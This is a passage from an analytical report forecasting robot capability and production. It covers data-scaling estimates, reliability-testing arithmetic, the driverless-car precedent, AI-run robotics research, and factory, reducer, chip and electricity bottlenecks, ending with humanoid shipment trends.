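| 300 hours | 17.1% | 13.4% |
| 1,200 hours | 22.6% | 21.0% |
| 5,000 hours | 27.3% | 23.5% |
| 30,000 hours | 44.1% | 31.1% |

Success rates varied widely between skills. When trained on the most data, the main robot succeeded in 77% of its attempts to wipe a surface but only 3% of its attempts to sweep. It had 824 hours of examples for wiping and 65 for sweeping. Neither robot closed a zip in 240 attempts. The success rate for straightening objects stayed at zero with up to 5,000 hours of data, then jumped to 30% at the next scale, so more data may produce a skill even when smaller amounts have had no effect.

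We can crudely estimate how much data it would take to reach 99% by extrapolating the odds of success, the ratio of successes to failures. With a hundred times as much data, the main robot's odds rose from 0.21 to 0.79, or 3.8 times. A 99% success rate means odds of 99, which is 125 times as high as 0.79. At the experiment's average rate of improvement, reaching it would take about 480 billion hours of data. At the faster rate between 5,000 and 30,000 hours, it would take 3.5 billion. AgiBot also compared different skills and found that those with ten times as much data had odds about seven times as high. If the main robot's odds improved at that rate, it would need 9 million hours.

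These estimates come from a single experiment and differ by a factor of about 50,000. The highest is probably too pessimistic, because all four models started with the same pretrained parts, so even the 300-hour model had learned from far more than 300 hours. The lowest is probably too optimistic, because the skills with the most examples may also be easier. Any date for capable robots extrapolated from such curves therefore depends mostly on which curve the forecaster chooses.

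Xiaomi reports higher success rates on an easier test. Its robots tidied shoes and sofas, packed bags and organised tables in unfamiliar rooms, and the second stage of training had included all four tasks. A model trained without the handheld-gripper data succeeded 26% of the time. The success rate rose to 53% with 2,500 hours of that data and 75% with 20,000 hours. The last doubling, from 10,000 to 20,000 hours, added only six percentage points.

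Robots handle unfamiliar objects better than they used to. *Experiences from Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2025) compares several control models on four real tasks, including folding shorts and unzipping a bag. The score of an older method called ACT fell from 48% in familiar conditions to 5% with new objects in new positions. The score of π0, which was pretrained on a large and varied collection of robot data, fell only from about 72% to 58%.

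General-purpose AI models can direct robots too, but slowly. In *World In-Context Learning for Agentic Robot Manipulation* (2026), the median attempt with OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol took 6.4 minutes, and about 80% of the time was spent waiting for the model. *Roboclock* (2026) describes six real tasks in which timing matters. Two of them take a person two or three seconds, and no model ever finished either one within four times that long. Faster chips or smaller models may fix this, and specialised control models already react much faster, but for now the AI systems that reason best are too slow for tasks like catching a falling cup.

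### Proving that failures are rare

Robots can do much better than this on a single task after practice. In *ENPIRE*, Xiao, Xie and colleagues (2026) used AI coding agents to train real robot arms to 99% success on tasks such as inserting pins and cutting cable ties. A trial counted as a success if the robot completed the task within eight retries. For the pins, the target was 50 successes in a row, which would show only that the failure rate is below about 6%, with 95% confidence.

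Even a true 99% success rate is far below what many jobs require. A robot that does one task a minute and fails 1% of the time fails about every 100 minutes. Failing only once in 10,000 hours would mean failing one task in 600,000.

Such rare failures take a long time to measure. Suppose they strike at random, at a constant rate of λ per hour. The chance of seeing none in T hours is then e^(−λT). To be 95% confident that the true rate is below λ, testers need that chance to be no more than 5%, so

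T = ln(20) / λ ≈ 3 / λ

Showing with 95% confidence that a robot fails no more than once in 10,000 hours on average takes about 30,000 hours of testing without a failure. One robot working day and night would need 3.4 years to complete the test, while a thousand robots would need 30 hours. If one failure occurs, the total rises to about 47,000 hours. Any substantial change to the software can mean starting again.

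The thousand robots also have to work in a realistic mix of conditions during the test. Thirty hours in one warehouse in June won't show how the robots perform in winter, and if they all run the same software, any flaw the test misses will affect all of them. A company with enough robots and test sites can still finish this kind of testing quickly.

Lowering the failure rate may take longer than measuring it. For three tasks, including inserting a peg and stacking blocks, *The Curse of Precision* (2026) reports that the failure rate falls as a power law as training data grow, so each tenfold cut in failures multiplies the data required by a constant factor. If ten times as much data cut failures to about a third, lowering the failure rate from 10% to 0.1% would take about 10,000 times as much data. The data required also rises steeply as the permitted error in position shrinks.

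Testing more robots at once does not reveal wear any sooner. For example, a gear in a robot's wrist might always break after 5,000 hours of use. A thousand new robots running for 30 hours each would pass a test that requires 30,000 total hours without a failure, even though the gear would later break in every one. To expose the problem, each robot would have to run for 5,000 hours, which takes about seven months of continuous work. If engineers then fitted a new gear, they would need another seven months to see whether it lasts beyond 5,000 hours.

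Real gears don't all break at the same age, so the weakest ones in a large fleet give earlier warning. Engineers can also shorten tests by overloading parts on a rig. By a standard rule for ball bearings, doubling the load cuts the expected life to an eighth, which would reduce seven months to less than four weeks. But as with heated batteries, overloading may miss what destroys the part in normal use, such as dust or old grease in a real kitchen.

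### Driverless cars as a precedent

Driverless cars worked in demonstrations long before they were in wide use. In October 2005, five driverless vehicles completed a 132-mile desert race organised by DARPA, the US military's research agency. Google began the project that became Waymo in 2009, and in October 2015 a blind man rode alone in one of its cars through Austin, Texas. Waymo opened a driverless service to the general public in the Phoenix area in October 2020, 15 years after the race and five years after the Austin ride.

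Six years later, the service is substantial but still small. Waymo had 4,000 cars in 15 American cities in October 2026 (Ramirez, *Waymo plans to quintuple fleet to 20,000, Semafor reports*), in a country with more than 250 million cars and light trucks. Its cars gave 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September 2026, but they drove nearly half of their miles without a passenger (Hubbard 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*).

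According to unnamed sources, Waymo plans to have 8,000 cars by the end of 2026 and 20,000 by the end of 2027, which would mean doubling the fleet about every six months. Waymo hasn't confirmed the plan. If it succeeds, most of the delay will have come before the fleet reached a few thousand cars.

One reason for such a slow start is that a company needs a large fleet to gather enough safety evidence, but nobody wants to release a large fleet before that evidence exists. The United States has a little over one road death per 100 million miles driven. By the formula above, a company would need about 250 million miles without a death to show that its cars have a lower death rate. At 200 miles a day each, 100 cars would take 34 years to drive that far, and 4,000 cars would take ten months. Companies developing robots that could kill someone will face the same problem.

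Many robots couldn't seriously hurt anyone, or could avoid doing so by stopping. When its software can't handle a situation, a robot arm behind a fence can stop until someone fixes the problem, which a car on a motorway can't safely do. Mistakes also matter less when the worst outcome is a torn box. The 15 years that self-driving cars took is therefore probably too pessimistic an estimate for factory and warehouse work. Most of those years also came before today's AI models, and a company starting now could write and test its software much faster.

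In other ways, robots are harder to develop than self-driving cars. Waymo could buy reliable cars and add sensors and computers, while robot makers are still developing hands that are both skilful and durable. Driving is also one job with published rules, whereas a capable robot has to do thousands of jobs. AgiBot's results for wiping and sweeping show how little one skill can help with a similar one. There is also no robot equivalent of the millions of cars that people were already driving, which could record useful data.

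Driverless taxis still rely on human workers. UA.News' *Waymo aims for 20,000 robotaxis by end of 2027* (2026) mentions remote operators who help cars out of difficult situations and depot staff who charge and maintain them. Removing the driver made wide service possible years before these other jobs could be automated, and robots may also spread while they still need human support.

### Would automated AI research solve robotics?

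Some recent results suggest that AI systems could take over much of the research. In August 2025, Anthropic asked employees with no robotics expertise to program a robot dog. In 2026, it repeated most of the exercise with its model Claude Opus 4.7 working alone. *Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026) reports that Claude finished four tasks in under ten minutes, compared with three hours for the faster human team, which was helped by an earlier Claude. But the tasks were mostly connecting sensors and writing software, and the exercise didn't test low-level control of the legs. Claude still couldn't get the dog to bring back a beach ball, which people with a handheld controller managed after some practice.

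Xiao and colleagues went further by letting AI agents run the experiments. People first helped the agents build a way to reset each task and judge the outcome automatically. The agents then read the literature, changed the training code and tried again on real robot arms. With one robot, the agents needed about five hours to learn to push a T-shaped block into place. With eight robots they needed two hours, which is only about 2.5 times as fast, partly because the agents spent more time reading one another's results while the robots stood idle. Better agents could probably get a larger speedup from the extra robots. All three AI systems in the comparison solved the block task in simulation, but two failed on the real robot.

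The agents in *SimEX* (2026) used simulation for rough experiments, to learn how a task works before using a robot. They learned to fold towels, scan barcodes and handle plates with only ten minutes of real-world practice and no human demonstrations. This is the strongest evidence here that cleverer research could replace a lot of physical data. But it covers only a handful of skills, and learning to fold a towel is much easier than folding every kind of laundry for a year without help.

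In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Tom Reed (2026) doubts that AI research can progress in isolation from the world in this way. He argues that AI systems become good at what they practise, and that AI companies have no record of how most jobs are done. Learning more from each example doesn't help if there are no examples. Simulation doesn't help much either, because researchers who have never seen the real task can't tell whether success in the simulator carries over to it. He concludes that the necessary data will come mainly from using AI throughout the economy.

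Reed is writing about all kinds of work, and he warns readers that his claims are bombastic. His argument fits some physical tasks less well than it fits politics or business, because a camera can check whether a pin is in its hole, and friction doesn't depend on what customers want. A robotics company can also build its own practice kitchens, and Reed accepts that AI companies might recreate parts of the economy themselves, though this would take time and money. But his point about simulation matches the results for MolmoB0T, whose simulated score kept rising after the real robot stopped improving.

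*Data-Driven Automation*, by the MIT economists Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026), models an economy in which data limit automation. Doing a task generates data that make machines better at it, and sometimes at related tasks. Automation can start quickly, but if the stock of machines stays fixed, the share of tasks that people do eventually shrinks only as a power law. For example, if that share falls in inverse proportion to the square root of time and reaches 40% after two years, it would reach 20% after eight years and 10% after 32. People keep the remaining tasks because they do them more cheaply, even where machines are able to do them. If the stock of machines grows as well, the model produces explosive growth. The model can't settle the argument about AI research, however, because it assumes that machines improve through data and leaves out better algorithms.

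Training data need not come from deployed robots, which strengthens the case for a quick solution. If 9 million hours were enough, 10,000 people with handheld grippers could record them in well under a year, for about $180 million at $20 an hour. Even 3.5 billion hours would cost about $70 billion, a large sum but not an impossible one for the largest companies. If AI research also made each hour of data several times as useful, robots that are fairly competent at most manual tasks could plausibly follow within a year or two.

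Recordings of people doing tasks with handheld grippers contain few examples of how a robot gets into trouble or recovers, because people don't make a robot's mistakes. They also provide no data on how a robot's wrist wears out. To learn about rare failures and wear, developers will still need large numbers of real machines doing real work. AI research can shorten the time this takes only by making tests more informative or robots more tolerant of faults.

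Developers don't have to finish that work before they start selling robots. *ROSA* (2026) predicts that robots will spread first in factories where people supervise them and handle exceptions, and cites the humanoids that Figure has placed in BMW plants. If each robot needs two minutes of help every 100 minutes, one person could in theory look after 50, though fewer in practice because some will get stuck at the same time. Each intervention also adds an example to the training data. A robot that lifts hospital patients can't start this way because it has to be reliable before hospitals use it.

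## Building factories and securing parts, chips and electricity

Once a robot works well enough to sell, someone has to make it in large numbers. A workshop can assemble a few hundred by hand, but making tens of thousands takes a factory. The factory can't finish any robots unless it has every necessary part.

### From the decision to build to the first robot

A new assembly plant goes through six stages. The times below are rough ranges, and the long ends mostly describe Western projects.

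| Stage | Typical time | What can overlap with it |
|---|---|---|
| Site and permits | 3 months to 2 years | Designing the line, ordering equipment |
| Building the shell | 4 to 12 months | Manufacture of the equipment, hiring |
| Equipment delivery | Weeks for standard machines, over a year for special ones | Site, permits and shell |
| Installation | 2 to 6 months | Building work in other parts of the plant |
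| Trial production | 1 to 3 months | Training, installing later lines |
| Ramp-up | 6 months to 2 years or more | Building the next factory |

Suppose a factory needs three months for permits, six to build the shell, nine for the equipment to arrive, three for installation and two for trial production. Done one after another, these stages take 23 months. If the company orders the equipment on the first day, it arrives just as the shell is finished, and the total falls to 14 months. But a single special machine that takes 18 months to arrive would bring the total back to 23 months, and finishing the shell sooner would not reduce it.

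Ordering factory equipment early is risky because much of it fits only one product design. *BotQ* describes how the American robot maker Figure prepared its latest humanoid for mass production. Parts that used to take over a week on a computer-controlled cutting machine now come out of steel moulds in under 20 seconds. These moulds are expensive and can take months to make, and changing a part's shape usually requires a new one. A company that is still redesigning its robot's hand can therefore put up the factory building, but buying all the equipment would be risky.

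Denain and Rivière base their best case of six to nine months in China on Tesla's car plant in Shanghai, which went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months. Chinese factories more often take 10 to 12 months. The Shanghai figure also leaves out preparation. Tesla signed its agreement with the city in July 2018, half a year before breaking ground. Tesla was also copying a production line that already made the same car in California, which the builders of the first large factory for a new robot could not do.

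Denain and Rivière expect building a factory to take two years or more in most Western countries. Tesla's plant near Berlin is a fair example. Workers began clearing the forest in February 2020, and Tesla delivered the first cars in March 2022. The plant took another year to reach 5,000 cars a week.

Converting a car plant is quicker, because the building, roads and electricity supply already exist. Denain and Rivière estimate that a full conversion in the United States takes 6 to 10 months. They say Ford's three-million-square-foot plant in Louisville switched from petrol to electric vehicles in 8 to 10 months. That looks more like a planned time than a measured one, because Ford stopped making petrol cars there only in December 2025, four months before Denain and Rivière published, and planned to launch its new electric truck in 2027.

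Tesla has since converted a car line to robot production. The last Model S and Model X cars left the line in Fremont, California, in early May 2026, and by 21 October the same space was producing Tesla's humanoid robot, Optimus, according to Infobae's *Tesla inició la producción de su robot Optimus* (2026). Teslarati's *Tesla reveals Optimus Academy, where robots teach themselves* reports that clearing out the old line took 46 days. The whole conversion took about five and a half months, slightly less than Denain and Rivière's range. But Tesla had announced the end of both cars in January, so it had time to order equipment before the line stopped.

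A small factory can also open quickly in the West. The humanoid maker 1X completed a 58,000-square-foot plant in Hayward, California, in a few months, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Robotics startup plans to build 10,000 home robots in California* (2026). The two-year figure applies to very large plants on empty land, and a company in a hurry would presumably start with existing buildings.

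### Planned and actual output

The date a new line produces its first robot is a poor guide to when it will reach its planned output. Tesla designed the Fremont line to make a million robots a year, about 60 times the world's humanoid production in 2025, and had installed most of the equipment by October. But according to a translation in Tesla Mag's *Optimus*, chief executive Elon Musk said it would take "at least a year, perhaps a little more" to reach 20,000 robots a week. If he is right, ramp-up will take at least twice as long as the conversion did.

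One reason is that many things have to go right at once. According to the Russian report *Tesla запустила серийное производство человекоподобных роботов Optimus в Калифорнии* (2026), Tesla still has to debug about 10,000 components and production parts. If each had a one-in-10,000 chance of causing a stoppage on a given day, the chance of at least one stoppage that day would be 1 − 0.9999^10,000, or 63%. Engineers have to find and fix these problems one by one, and some appear only after the line speeds up.

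Small failure rates also add up across assembly steps. If a robot goes through 50 steps and each succeeds 99.5% of the time, only 78% of robots reach the end without needing repairs. At 99.9% per step, 95% do. Figure checks its robots at more than 50 points during assembly and reported in spring 2026 that just over 80% passed the final tests the first time. It also had to qualify hundreds of suppliers before their parts were good enough to use.

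The number of robots Tesla makes while increasing production also depends on the shape of the ramp. If output rose in a straight line from zero to 20,000 robots a week over one year, Tesla would make about 520,000 that year. If output started at 20 a week and grew by a constant percentage to the same level, Tesla would make only about 150,000. Musk expects something closer to the second case, describing the ramp as an S-curve that starts with a "shallow slope".

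Tesla's record suggests some caution about the schedule. In March 2025, Musk told employees that he wanted to build 5,000 Optimus robots that year. By summer, Tesla had made only hundreds, according to one person with knowledge of the programme (Wayt and Drew, *Inside Tesla's Secretive Optimus Robot Program*). The company cut the target to 2,000, and heise online's *Optimus Bot* reports that even this soon looked doubtful. The main obstacle was the hand. By October, Tesla reportedly had a stock of robot bodies without hands or forearms and no clear date for finishing them (TrendForce, *Tesla Reportedly Scales Back Optimus Production as Hand Design Issues Stall Assembly*, 2025), so more factory space would not have helped it complete more robots.

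A year later, Tesla says the Fremont robots are its first of production quality, but had not published a count by early November 2026. The first ones go to an internal training programme, where Tesla eventually wants 10,000 to 20,000 robots practising tasks and collecting data. Deliveries to outside customers should begin in late 2027, according to *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem* (Lambert, 2026). At the shareholders' meeting in December, Musk likewise expected useful robots at scale around the fourth quarter of 2027, according to MarketBeat's *Tesla Explores Possible SpaceX Combination as Cybercab Takes Center Stage*.

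Figure's progress is faster but harder to interpret. In 2025, the company announced its first production line, for up to 12,000 humanoids a year. By spring 2026, it had delivered just over 350 of its newest model and reported that output had risen from one robot a day to one an hour in under 120 days, which it called a 24-fold improvement. One robot an hour would come to 8,760 a year if the line never stopped. With one eight-hour shift five days a week, it would come to about 2,080, and the improvement would be eightfold. The 350 robots amount to about two weeks of nonstop production at the new pace, so the hourly rate is better evidence of the line's capacity than of its usual output.

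Agility Robotics announced its RoboFab plant in Oregon in 2023, with a target of 10,000 humanoid robots a year. Denain and Rivière estimate that the plant was making 150 to 500 a year in early 2026, or 1.5% to 5% of the target. Weak demand may explain much of the gap, because few customers have enough useful work for a humanoid yet. If so, a much better robot could quickly bring the plant to full production, and manufacturing itself would cause less delay than Agility's figures suggest.

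Weak demand is a less convincing explanation for low production of home robots. 1X (2026) reports that customers reserved its entire first year of production, over 10,000 robots, within five days. The company planned to send customers their first robots in 2026, after using early units in its own laboratory and home tests, and to reach more than 100,000 robots by the end of 2027. These statements describe capacity and plans, and don't establish that the factory has produced close to 10,000 robots. In China, XPeng opened an automated humanoid line in September 2026 and aimed to begin mass production by the end of the year (Lambert, 2026, *XPeng starts IRON humanoid robot production as Tesla Optimus stalls*).

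### Space and workers for ten million robots a year

Denain and Rivière use RoboFab to estimate how much factory space a much larger industry would need. They assume that the 70,000-square-foot plant could make 6,000 robots a year, or 60% of its target, which is about 0.09 robots per square foot. That is reasonable for a mature factory, since car plants make about 0.1 vehicles per square foot. At that rate, making ten million humanoids a year would need about 110 million square feet, which they compare to 20 plants on the scale of Tesla's in Texas.

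At RoboFab's actual output, making the same ten million robots would take between 1.4 and 4.7 billion square feet of factory space. Nobody would build that much, but the comparison shows how much the estimate depends on a successful ramp-up. 1X's stated capacity of 0.17 robots per square foot is better than either figure.

The workforce estimate is less certain. Denain and Rivière allow 2,000 construction workers per plant, or 40,000 in all, and between 40,000 and 120,000 people to run the plants afterwards. RoboFab's planned staff of 500 for 70,000 square feet would imply nearly 800,000 workers across the full 110 million square feet. They acknowledge that RoboFab's staffing implies a larger number than theirs, but expect economies of scale to reduce it. 1X had just over 200 people at Hayward when it opened. If they could really make 10,000 robots a year, the full workforce would be about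 200,000 at the same output per worker.

Even 800,000 workers is a small number compared with the many millions of people with similar skills in the world's car industry. Denain and Rivière think companies could train most of the workers while the factories go up. Experienced engineers who can debug a new line are much scarcer, and twenty plants ramping up at once would all need them. AI could help more here than in most places, by analyzing the sensor data from every line and showing staff at each plant what has already worked elsewhere.

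### The parts that would run out first

To find the tightest supply, Denain and Rivière divide the world's yearly output of each component by the number that one robot needs. The lowest result is the ceiling on robot production:

ceiling = lowest value of (yearly supply of a part ÷ number of that part per robot)

Most parts for humanoid robots are plentiful. Each year the world makes about seven billion cameras, 31 billion tiny motion and pressure sensors, and two billion kilowatt-hours of batteries. If each robot carries two kilowatt-hours of batteries, ten million robots would use 1% of a year's battery production.

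The lowest ceiling comes from reducers, the compact gearboxes between a robot's motors and its joints. An electric motor works best when it spins fast, but it then produces little turning force, or torque. A 100-to-1 reducer slows 3,000 revolutions a minute to 30 and multiplies the torque by 100, minus losses to friction, so a small motor can lift a heavy leg. The gears have to fit very closely, because a tenth of a degree of slack in a shoulder joint can make a hand 70 centimetres away wobble by more than a millimetre.

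Humanoids use three main types of reducer. Designers use planetary reducers, in which several small gears circle a central one, in joints that carry a lot of weight, such as the hips. Cycloidal reducers, in which a lobed disc rolls around inside a ring of pins, often go in the elbows. Strain wave reducers save space in the wrists by pressing a thin, flexible gear against a rigid ring with slightly more teeth. If the flexible gear has 200 teeth and the ring has 202, each full turn of the motor moves the joint by two teeth, a ratio of 100 to 1.

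| Reducer | Yearly supply | Needed per humanoid | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planetary | 3 million | 6 | 500,000 |
| Cycloidal | 2 million | 4 | 500,000 |
| Strain wave | 12 million | 12 | 1 million |

Designers could replace some types of reducer with others, but that would help only modestly. If all 17 million reducers were interchangeable, they would be enough for about 770,000 humanoids at 22 each. The ceiling also assumes that humanoid makers get the whole supply. Factories made about 570,000 robot arms in 2025, and if each has six geared joints, they used some 3.4 million reducers. Humanoid makers would have to outbid the makers of those arms, and they need the arms for their own factories.

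Reducers are still much easier to make than chips. Their tolerances are measured in micrometres, about a thousand times looser than a chip's, and they don't require clean rooms. Denain and Rivière consider it a reasonable minimum for output to double by 2028 and quadruple by 2030, in line with current expansion plans. If demand surged hugely, they think output could plausibly grow 10 to 30 times, enough for 5 to 15 million humanoids a year. They expect Chinese suppliers to lead because these suppliers accept low profits and work close to the robot makers, which lets them change designs quickly.

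The upper figures require very fast growth. To increase output tenfold over three years, suppliers would have to double it every 11 months, and a thirtyfold increase would require doubling it every seven. If they spent the first year building factories, they would then have to double output every five to seven months. Gear makers also need precision grinding machines, so the makers of those machines would have to expand too.

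Other parts would run short soon after the reducers. Current supplies of torque sensors and of high-resolution encoders, which measure a joint's angle, are each enough for 1.25 million humanoids a year. There are enough planetary roller screws, which turn a motor's rotation into straight-line motion, for 1.5 million, and enough servo motors for about 4.5 million. Making ten million humanoids a year would take 20 times today's output of planetary reducers, eight times today's output of torque sensors and more than twice today's output of servo motors. Manufacturers publish little about the parts other than reducers, so Denain and Rivière suspect that the real supplies of those parts are larger.

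Dexterous hands could make the shortage worse. Denain and Rivière's standard robot has fairly simple hands and uses 22 reducers in total. They write that Tesla's current Optimus has roughly 50 actuators (motors with their gearing) per hand, though other descriptions of the robot give about 50 for both hands together. If every hand actuator needs its own small reducer, adding 50 would bring the total to 72 per robot, and adding 100 would bring it to 122.

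The present supply of reducers shouldn't be divided by these larger numbers, because finger reducers are so small that factories making reducers for shoulders and knees may be unable to produce them. The industry would need mostly new production lines. Robot makers could avoid the problem for a while by selling robots with simple grippers, since warehouse work seldom needs fingers and better software has let some grippers do precise jobs. It will be harder to leave out fingers in robots that have to do most of what a human worker does.

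The ceilings apply to the world's supply, and a single company can run short well before the world reaches them. Batteries are abundant, but Tesla told shareholders in mid-2026 that battery pack capacity was the main limit on its vehicle production. Custom parts can also be hard to get. Musk said in December that Tesla had designed nearly every Optimus component from scratch, so it has to make the parts itself or help its suppliers work out how to make them, according to Infobae's *Elon Musk quiere que Tesla fabrique un Cybercab cada 10 segundos* (2026). Tesla also faces restrictions on rare-earth magnets from China, which dominates their production. The magnets go into compact, powerful motors, and a country that can't import them has to build its own supply or accept heavier robots.

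### Waiting for chips and electricity

Some inputs take far longer to expand than the robot factories that need them.

| Input | Time | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Large power transformer, United States | About 2.5 years | Average wait in mid-2025 |
| Large gas turbine | About 4 years | One maker's order book, end of 2025 |
| Chip plant | 2.7 to 3.5 years | Two recent plants, start of construction to volume production |
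| Memory plant, United States | Nearly 4 years | One plant's schedule, start of construction to first wafers |
| Grid connection for a new power plant, United States | About 5 years | Typical project that opened in 2023, from application to operation |

Transformers change the voltage of electricity between power lines and the places that use it. The energy consultancy Wood Mackenzie put the average American wait for a large one at 128 weeks. A robot factory that needs a new substation could therefore be finished a year or more before it has enough power, which is another reason to convert a car plant that already has a connection.

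Most of the wait for a large gas turbine is time spent behind earlier orders. GE Vernova, one of the three companies that make most of the world's large gas turbines, ended 2025 with orders and reservations for roughly 80 gigawatts. It planned to produce about 20 gigawatts a year from mid-2026, so a new customer would be behind about four years of production. More factories could shorten the wait, but turbine makers are wary of building them because earlier booms ended with empty plants.

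Electricity supply probably wouldn't stop the first ten million robots. At an average of half a kilowatt each, they would use five of the roughly 3,500 gigawatts the world generates on average. Operators can also install solar panels and batteries much sooner than they can get a turbine or a new grid connection. According to ETV Bharat's *Tesla Starts Optimus Robot Production, Musk Eyes 20,000 Units A Week* (2026), Tesla reports record orders for its large batteries and says grid constraints are adding to demand. The growth of the power system would matter a great deal by the time there were a billion robots, which would use 500 gigawatts, a seventh of the world's present supply, not counting the mines, factories and data centres that support them.

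Chip plants take years to build even when money and political support are plentiful. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, began building its first plant in Arizona in April 2021 and reached volume production in late 2024. Its plant in Kumamoto, Japan, which makes older kinds of chips, took about 32 months. The memory maker Micron began building a plant in Idaho in 2023 and, at the end of 2025, expected its first wafers in mid-2027.

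Memory chips are already a small example of demand growing faster than factories can be built. Prices more than doubled around the end of 2025 as AI companies bought memory for their data centres, and in the short run manufacturers could do little except switch production from one kind of memory to another.

### Would chips be the tightest limit?

Chips could be the main bottleneck, partly because their factories take so long to build. A robot company can add an assembly plant in under a year and a reducer factory perhaps as quickly, but an advanced chip plant takes three years to build and then needs more time to raise the share of its chips that work. It also needs extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on a chip. Only the Dutch company ASML makes them, and it sold 44 in 2024. To double that number, ASML would need more mirrors and lasers from suppliers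 that are nearly as specialised. Robots would also compete with AI data centres for chips.

How much chip supply would limit robot production depends first on how many chips each robot needs. The robot maker 1X uses Nvidia's Jetson Thor, a computer that fits inside the robot. If each robot's main chip covers 600 square millimetres and a standard wafer yields 60 good chips, ten million robots a year would need about 14,000 wafers a month. TSMC originally planned its first Arizona plant for 20,000 wafers a month, so one plant of that size could supply them all. Memory demand would also be manageable, because the largest version of Jetson Thor has 128 gigabytes, and ten million of them would use roughly 4% of the computer memory the world makes in a year.

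Robots that rely on powerful AI models in data centres could need far more. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who studies AI risk, estimated in 2020 that a quadrillion calculations a second is probably enough to match a human brain, but considered anything from a hundredth to a hundred times that plausible. A modern server with eight AI chips performs about 30 quadrillion simple calculations a second and costs around $425,000, including its share of the building, cooling and power equipment. At the central estimate, one server could run 30 robots for about $14,000 each, less than the likely price of a robot's body. Ten million robots would need 2.7 million AI chips, which the industry can already make in a year. At the high estimate, each robot would need $1.4 million of computing equipment, and chips would be by far the tightest limit.

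People who doubt the bottleneck point out that at the central estimate, chip plants are a small part of the machines and buildings that an automated economy needs, so the chip sector can double in size without taking much steel or labour from other sectors. Many of a robot's chips, such as those that control its motors, also come from older plants that don't need ASML's most advanced machines. If AI developers keep reducing the computing needed for a given task, the existing chips will run more robots.

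Long construction times also don't have to limit growth if companies start enough plants early. If demand for chips doubles every year and a plant takes three years to build, manufacturers have to start building now for eight times today's demand. That is physically possible, but someone has to risk hundreds of billions of dollars on a forecast. Memory makers lost heavily in 2023 after expanding for demand that didn't last, so they have good reason to wait for firm orders. But if they wait, demand will have doubled three more times by the time their plants open.

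Tesla and Musk's rocket company SpaceX are building a chip plant called Terafab in Texas, partly to supply Optimus robots and apparently so that Tesla doesn't have to depend on other companies' caution. Early construction had started by December 2026. If Terafab progresses at the pace of TSMC's plants, it would reach volume production between mid-2029 and mid-2030, two to three years after Tesla hopes to be making 20,000 robots a week. Until then, the robots will need chips from existing plants.

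How fast robot production grows will probably determine when chips become the tightest limit. In the first few years, robot makers can take chips from less profitable uses. A robot that does $20 of work an hour, day and night, earns about $175,000 a year, so its maker can easily outbid a phone company for one processor. Outbidding other buyers stops helping once robots account for a large share of chip demand. Making chips for a billion robots a year would require about 70 plants the size of the one TSMC first planned for Arizona, even if each robot used only the modest on-board computer in the example above.

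## How many robots could be built in the first years

Published estimates of yearly output in the first years after a capable robot appears range from about 1.5 million humanoids to a billion. All of them assume the industry starts small. Denain and Rivière estimate 2025 output for five kinds of robot and calculate doubling times from the trend since 2022.

| Type | Output in 2025 | Doubling time |
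|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Quadrupeds (four-legged robots) | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robot arms | 570,000 | about 8 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |

Denain and Rivière trust the quadruped trend more than the humanoid one, because companies buy quadrupeds for inspection and security work. Chinese makers have also undercut the American pioneer Boston Dynamics by over 90%, with the cheapest models at about $1,600. Robot arms are a much older product, but their growth has revived before, when China expanded its manufacturing in the 2010s. The International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* gives a slightly higher figure for yearly installations of arms and other industrial robots, more than 600,000 in 2025, and forecasts 806,000 for 2029. At that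 pace, yearly installations would take over nine years to double.

Denain and Rivière calculate that the world would have about 75 million humanoids and 24 million quadrupeds in 2031 if all the trends continued, though they consider the humanoid figure much more speculative than the others. Both figures appear to be totals in existence rather than yearly output.

### Why the humanoid trend is weak evidence

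Research firms disagree on how many humanoids the industry makes. For 2025, Fortune (2026) cites Omdia's count of over 13,000, Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025* gives 16,000, the same total as Denain and Rivière, and IDC's *From Task Execution to Value Creation* (2026) gives over 18,000. The International Federation of Robotics' *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026) gives only about 7,000 because it includes only robots taller than 140 centimetres for commercial and professional use.

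The counts for 2026 give more similar growth rates. In the first half of the year, manufacturers shipped 19,100 humanoids according to WAM's *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says* (2026), over 22,000 according to Counterpoint Research (2026), and nearly 25,000 according to Koetsier's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share* (2026). Compared with the first half of 2025, these figures imply that shipments doubled every five to just over six months.

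Growth may have slowed slightly since then. IT之家's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台，服务场景成核心增长驱动力* (2026) reports that just over 16,000 humanoid robots were shipped worldwide in the third quarter, about 45% more than in an average quarter of the first half. That implies a doubling time of about eight months, though one quarter is weak evidence of a slowdown.

A six-month doubling time is weak evidence about future growth, partly because the industry is so small. According to Counterpoint, AgiBot alone shipped about 9,700 humanoids in the first half of 2026, more than the whole industry shipped in the first half of 2025. One company can therefore double the world's output by adding a few production lines. At ten million robots a year, another doubling would require about 20 more plants the size of car factories and many more parts.

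Research and education, performances and government data-collection centres took 69% of humanoid robots in the first half of 2026, down from 83.8% in 2025, according to IT之家's *IDC：今年上半年全球人形机器人出货近 2.5 万台同比增长 432.1%，中国独占 1.9 万台* (2026). Counterpoint attributes 13% of shipments to manufacturing and 5% to warehouses and logistics, together about 4,000 robots. Carmakers are running trials with "single-digit or sometimes double-digit numbers" of robots per plant, an official of the robotics federation said in The Straits Times' *Humanoid robots draw billions in investment, but just 7,000 sales worldwide*.

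Most of the growth in the third quarter came from robots that guide or serve visitors. AgiBot expects to have about 1,000 at the Chimelong theme parks by the end of the year. Theme parks and universities can't absorb millions of humanoids, so the trend can continue only if the robots become useful elsewhere. But Denain and Rivière think that building highly automated production lines, which demand has so far been too low to justify, could keep growth fast for some time.

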